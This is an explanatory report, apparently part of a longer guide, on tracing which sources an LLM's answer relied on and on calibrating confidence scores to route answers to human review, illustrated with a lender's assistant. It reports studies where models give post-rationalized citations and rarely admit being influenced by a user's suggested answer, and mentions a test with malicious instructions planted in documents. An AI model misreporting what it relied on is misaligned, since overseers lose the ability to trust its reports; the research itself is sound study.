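Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, Cohere's 104-billion-parameter model trained to answer from documents and cite them. They asked it real users' questions, each with five Wikipedia passages, and collected short phrases for which it had cited a passage, such as "Emperor penguin". They then added each phrase to another document without any factual context and asked the question again. If the model cited that document for the phrase, they took this as a sign of post-rationalization.

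| Document that received the phrase | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but had not cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The model repeated its original statement in 63% to 70% of cases. The 12% is 116 of the 936 cases in which it did so with a random document.

The paper's abstract misleadingly says up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. The 57% is a share of planted documents, which the researchers designed to attract citations, so it does not show how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. Some of those citations may also be reasonable, since a passage about large penguins that ends with "Emperor penguin" looks a bit like evidence. The 12% for random documents is better evidence that the model sometimes cites a document merely because the words match. The test also assumes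 that the planted phrase doesn't change how the model reaches its answer, and Wallat and colleagues say checking this would require looking inside the model.

### The removal test

A more direct test is to delete the cited passage and see whether the model would still give the same answer. The software keeps the question and the answer's wording fixed, and has the model compute the probability of that wording with and without the passage. Suppose the lender has removed the 2024 policy, so the prompt contains only the 2026 policy and the card terms:

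| Statement in the answer | Probability with the 2026 policy | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|
| The pause can last up to six months. | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Interest still accrues. | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Researchers usually compare the logarithms of these probabilities. The log probability falls by ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89 for the first statement and by 0.03 for the second.

The large fall shows that the six-month answer depended on the policy. It doesn't show that the policy supports the answer, because a passage the model misread would also cause a large fall. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes contributive attribution, which finds the sources that caused a statement, from corroborative attribution, which finds the sources that support it.

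The small fall for interest shows that the model would probably have written the statement without the policy, but it may still have taken the statement from the policy. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) used probes, small classifiers that try to detect where an answer came from. When the model could have answered a question from either its memory or the passage, the probes traced 87.1% of answers to the passage. If the probes are right, many passages that the removal test counts as unnecessary did contribute to the answer.

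A statement can also depend on a passage indirectly. For example, the earlier sentence about pausing in November and paying again in May follows from the six-month limit. If the software removes the policy but leaves the limit in the answer, its test of that sentence shows almost no change. *Tokengeist* (2026) handles this in long conversations by tracing a statement to the earlier text it depends on, then tracing that text to its own sources. With one small Qwen model, this raised the share of true sources found from 41.6% to 85.7%.

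### When two passages say the same thing

The removal test fails if the prompt contains the same fact twice. Suppose the lender's website has an FAQ page that repeats the six-month rule, and the search returns both this page and the policy. The probability of "six months" might be 0.90 with both, 0.90 with either one alone, and 0.05 with neither. Removing only one of them doesn't change the probability, so the test gives each a score of zero, even though the answer depends on the rule they share.

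Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often long documents with charts and tables repeat the facts needed to answer a question. In their test sample from one benchmark, 19.5% of questions had a copy of a required fact outside the source the benchmark lists. In a larger sample, the same was true of 14 of the 26 questions about financial reports. The researchers then took questions that four models had answered correctly and hid first the listed source, then every copy they had found. Between 41% and 56% of the answers stayed correct after the first step but not the second. These percentages are rough because each model was tested on only 25 to 32 questions.

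Removing every copy tests whether the answer depends on the fact, which is usually what the lender wants to know. But Yuan and colleagues point out that no combination of removals can show which copy the model read. Finding all the copies also takes work. GPT-6.1 Sol still gave 53% of its correct answers with every known copy hidden, perhaps from memory or from clues the researchers missed.

Shapley values offer a partial remedy. With two copies of a page, each contributes 0.85 if it is added first and nothing if it is added second, so each gets 0.425. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) proposes this method for sharing revenue among the documents behind a summary. The equal split is fair for that purpose, but it would be the same if the model had read only one of the copies. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026)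 notes that exact calculation is again feasible only for small numbers of documents.

### ContextCite

Testing sentences one at a time is slow as well as unreliable. The Wikipedia articles in one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' test sets averaged 166 sentences, and the longest had 872, so each answer would need that many extra runs of the model. Their method, ContextCite, needs far fewer:

1. It splits the context into sentences and draws random subsets, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half.
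2. For each subset, the model computes the probability of the original answer, which the software converts to log odds.
3. The software fits a lasso, which predicts the log odds from which sentences are present and sets most weights to zero. A sentence's weight is its score.

KernelSHAP uses a similar regression but weights the subsets differently. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' comparison, ContextCite's equal weights found more influential sentences, especially with few subsets.

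ContextCite works well with 32 subsets, so explaining an answer takes about 32 times as much computation as generating it. The software can do the runs in parallel and reuse them for every statement in the answer. Thirty-two runs are enough because most statements depend on only a few sentences. The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences a statement depends on, but only logarithmically with the total number of sentences.

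Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured accuracy by removing the top-scoring sentences and recording how far the log probability of the answer fell. They also checked whether the scores correctly ranked the effects of new random removals. ContextCite, using 32 subsets, consistently matched or beat methods based on attention weights, gradients and similarity of meaning, across three datasets and two small models. In another test, they planted malicious instructions in documents, and ContextCite gave those instructions the highest score more than 95% of the time, though at least two of the four sets of attacks contained only about 20 examples.

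Duplicates still cause trouble, but less than before. Here is what a linear fit to all four combinations of the two pages would give, leaving out the lasso's penalty:

| Pages left in the prompt | Actual probability of "six months" | Linear model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 90% | 97% |
| Either one | 90% | 71% |
| Neither | 5% | 16% |

Both pages get the same positive score, which is much better than zero, but the linear model wrongly predicts that removing one page would matter. More copies make this worse. With five copies, a random subset leaves them all out only once in 32 draws on average, so ContextCite's samples might never include a case where the answer fails. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest holding back a few subsets to check the linear model's predictions, which would be a sensible routine for a lender whose documents repeat each other.

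### Faster and cheaper methods

Later researchers have mostly tried to reduce the computation required. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) run the removals once on a set of training examples to learn which of a model's attention heads best predict the effects of removal. An attention head is a component that determines how heavily the model draws on each earlier word. The software can then score the sources of a new answer from the attention weights alone. This was about as accurate as repeating the removals for every answer and several times more efficient.

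Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) estimate the effect of removing each piece of the prompt separately in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*. The number of model runs depends on the accuracy required, not on the prompt's length, and they prove a limit on the error. The proof assumes that the model responds smoothly as software gradually turns down parts of the prompt. They tested the method on a model with only one billion parameters. Even perfect estimates would not solve the problem of duplicates, because they would still cover only the effect of removing one piece at a time.

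*SelfCite* instead changes the model's citations. This 2025 paper rewards an eight-billion-parameter model during training for citing passages whose removal affects its statement.

Asking the model what it relied on would take even less work, but current models answer this badly. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven leading models questions together with a user's suggested answer, then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as having influenced the model if it gave the suggested answer at most once in those four attempts, and as having had no influence if it did so at least three times. The models' statements about whether the suggestion had influenced them had a balanced accuracy between 0.50 and 0.66, where guessing scores 0.50. Most models rarely reported the influence.

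With passages, models can also make the opposite error. Zhou and colleagues found that a Qwen model credited passages that had not affected its answer, which resembles post-rationalized citation. Further training on the results of removal tests raised its balanced accuracy on those passages from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84. They still recommend rerunning the model without each piece of information when the stakes are high.

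The lender could do the same even if its supplier doesn't reveal probabilities, because it only needs to count answers. Running the removal test on an open model instead would be a poor substitute. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared the effects of removing sentences across pairs of models and found a median agreement of only 0.451, lower than the agreement between the models' predictions.

### How one model decides to cite

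Removal tests show what an answer depends on, but not how the model produces a citation. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (Van Dort and Heuss, 2026) studied this inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers gave the model each question twice, once with a one-sentence document that contained the answer ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with a sentence of the same form about something else. They copied internal activations, the numbers the model computes at each step, from one run into the other. After each swap, they measured how strongly the model preferred an opening bracket, which starts a citation, to a full stop. For example, if this preference is +4 with the right document and −4 with the wrong one, a swap that moves it from −4 to 0 recovers half the effect.

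An early layer appeared to mark "Uganda" in the document, and the model carried that mark to "Uganda" in the question. Swapping the activations at that word in the question between runs was enough to restore or break the citation, although the question's text was the same in both. Activations at the answer were not among the most decisive. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the decision to cite relies heavily on matching names between the question and the document, and may run separately from the process that produces the answer.

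They could also change the citations without changing the answers much. Making the components they had identified 20% stronger restored more than 90% of missing citations and had a negligible effect on whether answers were correct. Weakening a stricter selection of components by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations.

This is good evidence that a citation need not follow from the way the model found its answer, but it doesn't show that the model ignored the document. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced the answer, so they can't tell how far that process overlaps with choosing a citation. The design may also have exaggerated the role of names. If the wrong documents were about other places or people, matching names was enough to rule them out. A harder test would use a document about Uganda that doesn't mention its capital. Similarly, matching terms would not show which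 of the lender's two policies to cite, because both mention job loss and mortgage payments.

The study covered one small model and short factual questions with a single document. When the researchers strengthened the same components on questions that needed several documents, the share of answers with exactly the right citations rose only from 0.1% to 2.4%.

### When support is enough

A customer who asks whether interest accrues does not need to know whether the cited policy produced the answer. If the policy is in force and contains the rule, the customer has good reason to believe the answer, even if the model generated it from what it learned in training.

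Even if the cited policy supports the assistant's answers, the lender can't tell from that what the assistant will do after the policy changes. Suppose the lender stops charging interest during a pause. A model that has been answering from memory may keep telling customers that interest accrues, and may even cite the new policy for it. Hundreds of citations that supported the assistant's answers before the change would not have revealed this risk.

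For this purpose, the lender should edit the passage instead of deleting it. Wallat and colleagues suggest a similar condition for faithfulness, that changing the relevant information in a cited document should change the statement or how the model arrives at it. Suppose two assistants both give "interest still accrues" a probability of 0.95 with the policy and 0.92 without it, so the removal test can't distinguish them. If the lender changes the passage to say that interest stops, the probability might fall to 0.04 for one assistant and stay at 0.90 for the other. Only the first is safe to use after the change. The lender would have to edit every copy of the rule, or the assistant might follow an old one.

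Removal is more useful for investigating a complaint. If the assistant told a customer "three months" with both policies in its prompt, the lender can delete the 2024 policy and run the question again. A sharp fall in the probability of "three months" would suggest that the old policy caused the answer. If the probability barely moved, the lender would have to look for another copy of the old rule, or consider whether the model had learned "three months" in training.

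## How a model's confidence is measured and calibrated

The lender can run a removal test after a complaint, but it needs a quicker method to decide which answers a person should review before the customer sees them, so it uses a confidence score. The credit model produces a score with every prediction, while for the assistant the lender has to choose among several kinds of score. The lender then has to check both that answers with a score of 0.9 are right about 90% of the time and that wrong answers tend to score lower than right ones, because a score can pass either check and fail the other.

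### Where the scores come from

The credit model's confidence is the class probability it already outputs, so measuring it takes no extra computation. This probability reflects how often similar borrowers defaulted in the past, but it doesn't show whether an applicant is unlike any past borrower. If nobody in the training data had debt above 90% of income, the trees contain no split above that level. An applicant who owes five times their income then gets the same score as an otherwise identical applicant who owes 90%.

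A language model also produces a probability for each token. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, but the product shrinks as the answer gets longer, so 20 tokens at 0.95 each give 0.36. Developers often use the geometric mean instead, which here is 0.95. CVS Health's *Confidence Score Calibration Demo* computes a score from the token probabilities of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

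Token probabilities take almost no extra work to obtain if the supplier reveals them, but they depend on the wording as well as the content. For example, an assistant might give a probability of 0.50 to "six months", 0.30 to "up to six months" and 0.15 to "half a year". The most likely wording gets only 0.50, although all three express the same rule and their probabilities add up to 0.95.

The lender could ask the assistant how sure it is, which takes one more short call and works with any supplier. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, showed models their own answers to multiple-choice questions and had them pick one of ten confidence grades, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These grades separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the token probabilities did.

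Another option is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures agreement in meaning. The software puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, and then calculates

H = −Σ p × ln(p),

where p is the share of answers in each group. If seven of ten answers give six months, two give three months and one says that no pause is possible, H is 0.80. If all ten give six months in ten different wordings, H is 0, whereas the same formula applied to the wordings would give 2.30. The lender pays for ten answers instead of one, plus the comparisons between them. It also gets a number that isn't a probability, so it must work out from past cases how often answers with a given entropy are right.

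A trained checker is a separate model that learns from answers staff have marked right or wrong. Its input can be the answer's text or, if the lender runs an open model, that model's internal activations. Kumaran and colleagues found that the activations just before an answer held more information about confidence than either the token probabilities or the stated grades, so a checker that uses them may do better than both. But the checker needs many labelled answers and may miss kinds of mistake that staff never marked.

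For cited answers, the lender can also use an entailment model's estimate of whether the passages support each statement. If three statements score 0.98 and one scores 0.40, the average is still 0.84. The customer may act on the unsupported statement, so the lender should use the lowest score. This requires one check per statement, and Xu and colleagues' comparison showed that such models agree only roughly with human judges.

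Suppose the search finds only the withdrawn 2024 policy. The assistant may give "three months" a high probability, rate its answer "Almost certain" and repeat it ten times out of ten. The passage also supports the answer. Only a checker that uses the policy's date and was trained on similar mistakes has much chance of giving the answer a low score.

### Calibration error

To measure calibration, the lender needs a set of answers that staff have marked right or wrong. Suppose they mark 1,000:

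| Confidence | Answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 90% | 0.05 too high |
| 0.70 | 400 | 75% | 0.05 too low |

Expected calibration error is the average size of the gap, with each group weighted by its share of the answers:

0.6 × |0.90 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.75 − 0.70| = 0.05.

Ignoring the direction of the gaps is important because gaps in opposite directions would otherwise cancel out. The average confidence here is 0.85 and 84% of the answers were right, so a lender that compared only those two figures would find a difference of 0.01 and miss most of the problem.

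Real scores take many values, so the software first sorts them into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9. The result depends partly on the bins. With only 20 answers in each, even a perfectly calibrated score of 0.80 would typically differ from the observed accuracy by about seven percentage points by chance.

### Calibrated but useless

The lender could eliminate the calibration error by giving every answer a confidence of 0.84, since 84% of the answers are right. But any threshold would then accept either all 1,000 answers or none of them.

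ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* argues that calibrated probabilities give reliable estimates of average losses but don't necessarily help with decisions about individual cases. If each wrong answer costs £50, the lender can correctly forecast a loss of £8,000 per 1,000 answers but can't tell which 160 answers to hold back.

The lender therefore has to measure ranking as well. AUROC, the ROC-AUC measure used earlier for ShapPFN, is here the chance that a random right answer has a higher confidence score than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It depends on both calibration and ranking, and lower is better.

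| Scores for the two groups | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.1315 |
| 0.84 and 0.84 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.1344 |
| 0.90 and 0.75 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.1290 |

Recalibration is meant to produce scores like those in the last row, which match each group's observed accuracy and differ between groups. It doesn't improve the AUROC, so a lender whose scores barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones needs a better source of confidence scores.

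### How recalibration works

Temperature scaling divides the model's logits, the raw scores from which it computes probabilities, by a single number τ:

softmax(z / τ)

Here z stands for the logits, and softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. A τ above 1 makes the model less confident, and a τ below 1 makes it more confident.

With two options, this is the same as dividing the log odds by τ. In the lender's sample, a τ of 1.34 correctly lowers 0.95 to 0.90, but it also lowers 0.70 to 0.65, when 75% of those answers were right. A single τ can't correct both errors, because the high scores need to come down and the low ones need to go up. The calibration error falls only from 0.05 to 0.039, and no other τ does better.

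Kumaran and colleagues chose τ using 1,000 questions and ran their main experiments on another 1,000. Temperature scaling can change the order of the confidence scores when questions have four options, as theirs do, although they say it keeps the order the same. The order never changes with two options. Suppose the probabilities are 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15 for one question and 0.50, 0.48, 0.01 and 0.01 for another. The first question has the higher top score, but with τ = 2 the top scores become 0.39 and 0.44, so the second is higher. The lender should therefore measure AUROC again after scaling.

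Isotonic regression is more flexible. It replaces each score with the accuracy observed at that score, but never gives a higher score a lower result. If 70% of 100 answers scored at 0.60 were right but only 64% of 100 answers scored at 0.70 were, the software merges the two groups and gives both 0.67. The lender's sample needs no merging, so 0.95 becomes 0.90 and 0.70 becomes 0.75, which removes the error completely.

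Isotonic regression is more flexible but needs more labelled data, because it requires a reliable accuracy figure for every group, while temperature scaling estimates one number from the whole sample. If 90 of 100 answers in a group were right, the margin of error for that group is about six percentage points. Merging groups also gives some answers the same score, which can make the ranking less precise. With either method, the lender should check the result on answers it did not use for fitting, or it will underestimate the error.

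Labeling the assistant's answers takes staff time, because someone has to compare each one with the policy manual. The credit model's labels don't require this work, but the lender must wait to see who defaults, and it has no labels for the applicants it refused. The lender can therefore check whether a predicted risk of 10% is accurate among its borrowers, but it has no direct way to check a predicted risk of 85%.

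### Why changed inputs undo it

A recalibrated score reflects how often answers with similar scores were right in the past. It stays accurate if the only change is that the assistant gets more questions that are easy for it, because those questions get high scores and the assistant usually answers them correctly. It becomes inaccurate when answers with the same score start being right more or less often than before.

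Suppose the lender launches a new type of mortgage. Questions about it soon make up 30% of the answers that score 0.90, and the assistant gets half of them wrong. Accuracy at that score falls to

0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78%,

but the score is still 0.90. A recession can do the same to the credit model, and a supplier's update can do it to the assistant overnight. The lender has to keep labelling a sample of recent cases and refit when the gap grows.

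### What post-training does to calibration

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers post-train it to be useful, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI showed that post-training had damaged the model's calibration, raising the calibration error on a set of multiple-choice questions from 0.007 to 0.074. OpenAI has long since replaced that model, but the likely reason for the damage still applies.

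Suppose "six months" is the right answer to 70% of questions that look the same to the model, and "three months" is right for the rest. Let p be the probability the model puts on "six months". Training on text penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, and the average penalty is lowest when p is 0.70. Now suppose post-training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is

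0.7 × p + 0.3 × (1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p,

which is highest when p is 1. The training pushes the model towards complete confidence in an answer that is right 70% of the time.

Post-training doesn't have to ruin calibration, because its effect depends on the reward. If the penalty were the squared gap between p and the outcome, its average would be 0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p², which is again lowest at 0.70. TypeSafe AI, a company that sells a model built for calibrated decisions, blames RLHF for overconfidence in chat models and says this overconfidence makes human supervision necessary. The claim about RLHF fits the GPT-4 result, but the claim about supervision is much less convincing, since even a perfectly calibrated model would sometimes be wrong.

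### Whether models act on their own confidence

A lender might hope to skip all this by telling the assistant not to answer unless it is sure. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether models use their confidence in this way. GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The researchers then repeated the questions with a fifth option for not answering, and fitted this formula:

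Pr(no answer) = σ(β₀ + β_C × confidence + β_D × difficulty)

The function σ turns log odds into a probability, and the β terms are fitted weights. If we ignore difficulty, a β₀ of 4 and a β_C of −10 would mean that the model declines 73% of the time at a confidence of 0.30, half the time at 0.40 and 27% of the time at 0.50. The model would have an implicit threshold of 0.40.

The models' confidence in the first round predicted which questions they declined in the second. Its effect was about ten times as large as those of other predictors, such as how easily a search could find relevant text. Adding the stated grades to the token probabilities improved the prediction of which questions the models declined, even though the grades predicted correctness less well than the probabilities did. When the researchers instead told the models to decline below a given confidence level and varied that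 level, the models' behaviour changed accordingly.

The researchers also tried to show that confidence causes the behaviour. They took 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions that Gemma had answered correctly and calculated the difference between its average activations on the two sets. Adding this difference to the activations on new questions made Gemma decline to answer less often, and subtracting it made Gemma decline more often.

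That evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers sorted the questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in declining, so the difference they added already included a tendency to answer rather than decline. We would therefore expect adding it to reduce the number of questions the model declined.

They also left out Llama 3.1 70B because it declined only 4% of the time. The lender can expect an instruction like "say if you're not sure" to have some effect on many models, but on some it may do almost nothing. The lender also won't know what threshold the model applies. A separate score that the lender can measure and recalibrate is safer.

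### Typed decision interfaces

In September and October 2026, several companies released models that include confidence in their output. A typed decision interface returns a probability for each option of a fixed question instead of text. The lender could send it a customer's message with the options "payment pause", "complaint" and "other", then use the three probabilities to route the message.

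TypeSafe AI opened early access to its model, Jev, on 15 September. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), a profile that draws on the company's documentation, describes three main types of question. In a Choice question, Jev selects from options the developer supplies, while a Score question asks for a rating on a defined scale and a Noul question asks how likely a statement is to be true. The Indian Express reports that Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output, and that TypeSafe trained it only on synthetic data.

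OpenAI followed with its Decisions API, which it previewed on 29 September and released to all customers on 22 October. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供 GPT-6 Lunaを基盤に高速化* (2026) reports that the API runs on GPT-6 Luna, offers much the same three types of answer as Jev, and costs $0.10 per million input tokens. One request can hold up to 400 questions. According to OpenAI's developer reference, a question's instructions can include text, images and structured JSON data. Mynavi News adds that Perplexity and Cloudflare also offer decision models.

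TypeSafe advertises "calibrated confidence" and calls its training method "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions". According to AI Engineer, the aim is for answers with a probability of 80% to be right about 80% of the time. According to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI открыла новый API*, OpenAI reconfigured Luna for speed and cost instead of building a specially calibrated model, though it plans to add specialised training later. A score of 0.9 may therefore not mean the same thing in both services.

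Public rankings don't settle whether a model's confidence is well calibrated. UA.News' *OpenAI opens Decisions API to all customers* reports that OpenAI's model ranked eighth in one index of decision models and fourteenth in another, the Artificial Analysis Decision Index. The latter is a weighted average of four benchmarks, and a single average can't show whether a model is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.8.

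### An independent test of Jev

Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested Jev and Laya, an open-source alternative, on social media posts. "System One" is TypeSafe's term for such models, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, intuitive thinking. Both models had to decide whether a post was harmful or which rule it broke. Jev's results in the main comparison were:

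| Benchmark | All decisions right | AUROC of confidence | Share with confidence of 0.8 or more | Right among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PluRule, six large Reddit communities | 65.1% | 0.700 | 45.0% | 79.5% |
| PluRule, full test set | 53.6% | 0.663 | 41.0% | 67.6% |
| HateModerate | 51.0% | 0.749 | 35.5% | 75.8% |
| OLID | 73.5% | 0.718 | 54.6% | 85.5% |
| HateXplain | 66.1% | 0.628 | 48.3% | 74.9% |
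| ModerationBench | 86.7% | 0.823 | 71.9% | 94.3% |

Jev's confidence was useful for ranking decisions, since those with high confidence were more accurate on every benchmark. If the confidence were also calibrated, at least 80% of the decisions in the last column would be right, but four of the six figures are below 80%. Some of the apparent errors may be disagreements about what counts as offensive, which would make Jev look more overconfident than it is.

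Jev's calibration also changed with the information in the prompt. On comments from the six Reddit communities, its calibration error was 7.3 percentage points when it received both similar past decisions and written rules, with the rules limited to those that appeared in the training data. With past decisions alone, the error was 16.5 points, even though average confidence (68.0%) was close to average accuracy (71.2%), because large amounts of overconfidence and underconfidence mostly cancelled out in the averages. A lender using such a model should therefore recalibrate it whenever the form of the prompt changes.

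Mazzoni and Failla tested the confidence value that choice questions return separately from their probabilities, so these figures don't directly test TypeSafe's claim about the probabilities. AI Engineer describes the confidence value as a summary of how concentrated the probabilities are. Suppose one question has two options at 0.60 and 0.40, and another has one option at 0.60 and eight at 0.05. The top option is equally likely to be right in both, but the probabilities are more concentrated in the first. A developer who sets a threshold on concentration as though it were the chance of being right will let through more errors than expected.

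The evidence on the probabilities themselves is more favourable. On ModerationBench, where 30% of posts were unsafe, Jev's probabilities had Brier scores between 0.094 and 0.121. Giving every post a 30% probability would score 0.210. Laya did much worse, scoring between 0.255 and 0.447, and under some conditions its confidence was no better than chance at separating right decisions from wrong ones. Because a Brier score depends on both ranking and calibration, Jev's results don't show that posts it rates 80% likely to be unsafe are unsafe 80% of the time. The tests also used social media posts, so they don't show how well Jev would do on loan files.

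### Fixed options can still be wrong

TypeSafe promises "Zero Hallucinations" on its website, and The Indian Express reports the argument that Jev can't hallucinate because users supply the context and define the possible outputs. *What is Jev?* (Kumari, 2026) reports a narrower claim, that Jev can't produce type errors, which are outputs that don't match the required format. The narrower claim is plausible because software can restrict an answer to a list, but it can't ensure that the model picks the right item.

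On HateModerate, which has 41 policies and a "no rules broken" option, Jev gave the exact answer for 29.4% of sentences with only the written policies and 51.6% with similar past decisions as well. Laya, given only the policies, flagged every sentence that broke one but gave the exact answer only 6.2% of the time. All of these wrong answers were among the valid options.

The right answer may also be missing from the list. In some of Mazzoni and Failla's tests, the options included only rules that appeared in similar past decisions. For comments that broke a rule about relevance, the correct rule was on the list just 9.1% of the time. When it was missing, the probabilities still had to add up to 1, so they were all assigned to wrong options. Similarly, if the lender asks the model whether a customer wants a "payment pause" or a "complaint", a message about a lost card will get a probability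 for each. Adding "none of these" gives the model a correct option, though it may not choose it.

Jev also evaluates each question in a request separately, so its answers can contradict each other. It might give 0.9 to "this customer has lost their job" and 0.6 to "this customer is employed". The lender's software can check for such conflicts, but outdated context would be harder to detect. A typed model asked to choose between three months and six, given only the outdated 2024 policy, could return "three months" at 0.97 in the right format.

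## How a confidence threshold sends cases to people

Even with a calibrated confidence score, the lender has to choose a threshold above which the assistant answers customers without a person checking first. The best threshold depends on how much mistakes and reviews cost.

### Working out the threshold from costs

The basic rule comes from C. K. Chow's work on character recognition machines that can reject a character instead of guessing. Chow (1957) weighted errors, rejections and correct answers to find the best design. His later paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), describes the best rule for rejecting and relates the error rate to the rejection rate.

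Suppose that a wrong answer costs the lender £100 on average, a review costs £5 in staff time, and reviewers get 3% of cases wrong. If p is the probability that the assistant is right, the expected costs are

automatic answer: (1 − p) × £100

review: £5 + 0.03 × £100 = £8.

The automatic answer is cheaper when 1 − p is below 0.08, so the threshold is 0.92. In general, the lender should automate when

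confidence > 1 − (review cost / error cost) − reviewer's error rate.

The reviewer's error rate limits how high the threshold can go. Even if a mistake cost £1 million, so that the £5 cost of a review hardly mattered, the threshold would be just under 0.97, because above 0.97 the assistant is right more often than the reviewer.

The lender's 0.80 threshold for credit decisions makes sense only if a review, including the reviewer's mistakes, costs a fifth as much as a wrong decision. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same figure as an example and notes that probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. The scores therefore only need to be on the correct side of the threshold.

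A single threshold also assumes that both kinds of wrong credit decision cost the same, which is unlikely. Suppose a default costs £4,000, turning away a good customer costs £400, and a review costs £40 including the reviewer's mistakes. The lender should then approve automatically only below a 1% risk of default (0.01 × £4,000 = £40) and refuse automatically only above 90% (0.10 × £400 = £40). Review costs can vary too, since a complaint takes longer to check than a question about fees. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a separate review cost for each case.

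All of this assumes that confidence is the true probability of being right. In the earlier sample of 1,000 answers, those with a confidence of 0.95 were right only 90% of the time. With a threshold of 0.92, the lender would automate these answers at an average cost of £10 each, even though a review costs £8. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a separate threshold for each class as a partial remedy. The lender should at least check its threshold against real results.

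### Coverage and selective error

Coverage is the share of cases that the system handles without a person, and selective error is the error rate among those cases. Raising the threshold lowers coverage. It also lowers selective error if answers with higher confidence scores are more often correct.

*Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026) measured this trade-off for Jev, the typed decision model introduced earlier. Jev checked proposed answers to exam questions in 23 languages, chose the better of two responses, and rated responses from 1 to 5. Confidence here is the probability Jev gave to the option it chose.

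| Threshold | Checking answers: right (coverage) | Choosing the better response: right (coverage) | Rating responses: right (coverage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.6% (100%) | 74.6% (100%) | 35.9% (100%) |
| 0.70 | 94.9% (82%) | 78.7% (82%) | 46.9% (30%) |
| 0.90 | 98.5% (47%) | 84.0% (53%) | 62.9% (4%) |
| 0.95 | 99.2% (28%) | 86.7% (38%) | 69.3% (2%) |

The lender can use these figures to test its cost rule. If the assistant's answers followed the same pattern as Jev's answer checks, 1,000 of them would cost:

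| Threshold | Errors that reach customers | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 104 | 0 | £10,430 |
| 0.70 | 42 | 183 | £5,630 |
| 0.90 | 7 | 530 | £4,960 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 720 | £5,990 |

The cheapest of the four thresholds is 0.90, close to the 0.92 that the formula gives. Raising it to 0.95 would prevent five more errors but require 190 more reviews. The cases between 0.90 and 0.95 are wrong about 2.6% of the time, so automating them costs £2.60 each, much less than an £8 review. The cases between 0.70 and 0.90 are wrong 9.9% of the time and are worth reviewing. A lender that looked only at the average error above its threshold would miss this difference.

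The same threshold would be a bad choice for the other two tasks. When Jev was at least 0.90 confident in its choice between two responses, it was wrong 16% of the time. At the lender's costs, reviewing every case would be cheaper than using any threshold in the table. The lender should therefore set a separate threshold for each task, using labelled cases from that task.

Recalibration that keeps all the scores in the same order can't improve the trade-off between coverage and selective error. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves that every achievable pair of the two stays the same and only the threshold the lender has to set changes.

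### A threshold that was too cautious

Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026), in *RobustDefect-LLM*, tested a system that sorts images of steel surfaces into six types of defect. The system sent an image to a person if its confidence was below 0.90 or its top two options were within 0.10 of each other. The model was right on 268 of 270 test images, but the 0.90 threshold sent 237 of them to people:

| Confidence | Images | Errors | Handling |
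|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.60 | 14 | 2 | Person |
| 0.60 to 0.90 | 223 | 0 | Person |
| 0.90 or more | 33 | 0 | Automatic |

People would have to review about 118 images for each error caught, which makes sense only if catching one error is worth at least 118 reviews. The model's confidence was much too low in the middle group, where it averaged 0.80 although every answer was right.

A threshold of 0.60 would have caught both errors with 14 reviews. But we know that only from the test results, and a threshold chosen to catch two past errors may miss future ones. The 33 automated images are also weak evidence for the 0.90 threshold. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya calculate a 95% confidence interval of 89.4% to 100% for accuracy, so the true error rate could be above 10%.

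### Certifying a threshold

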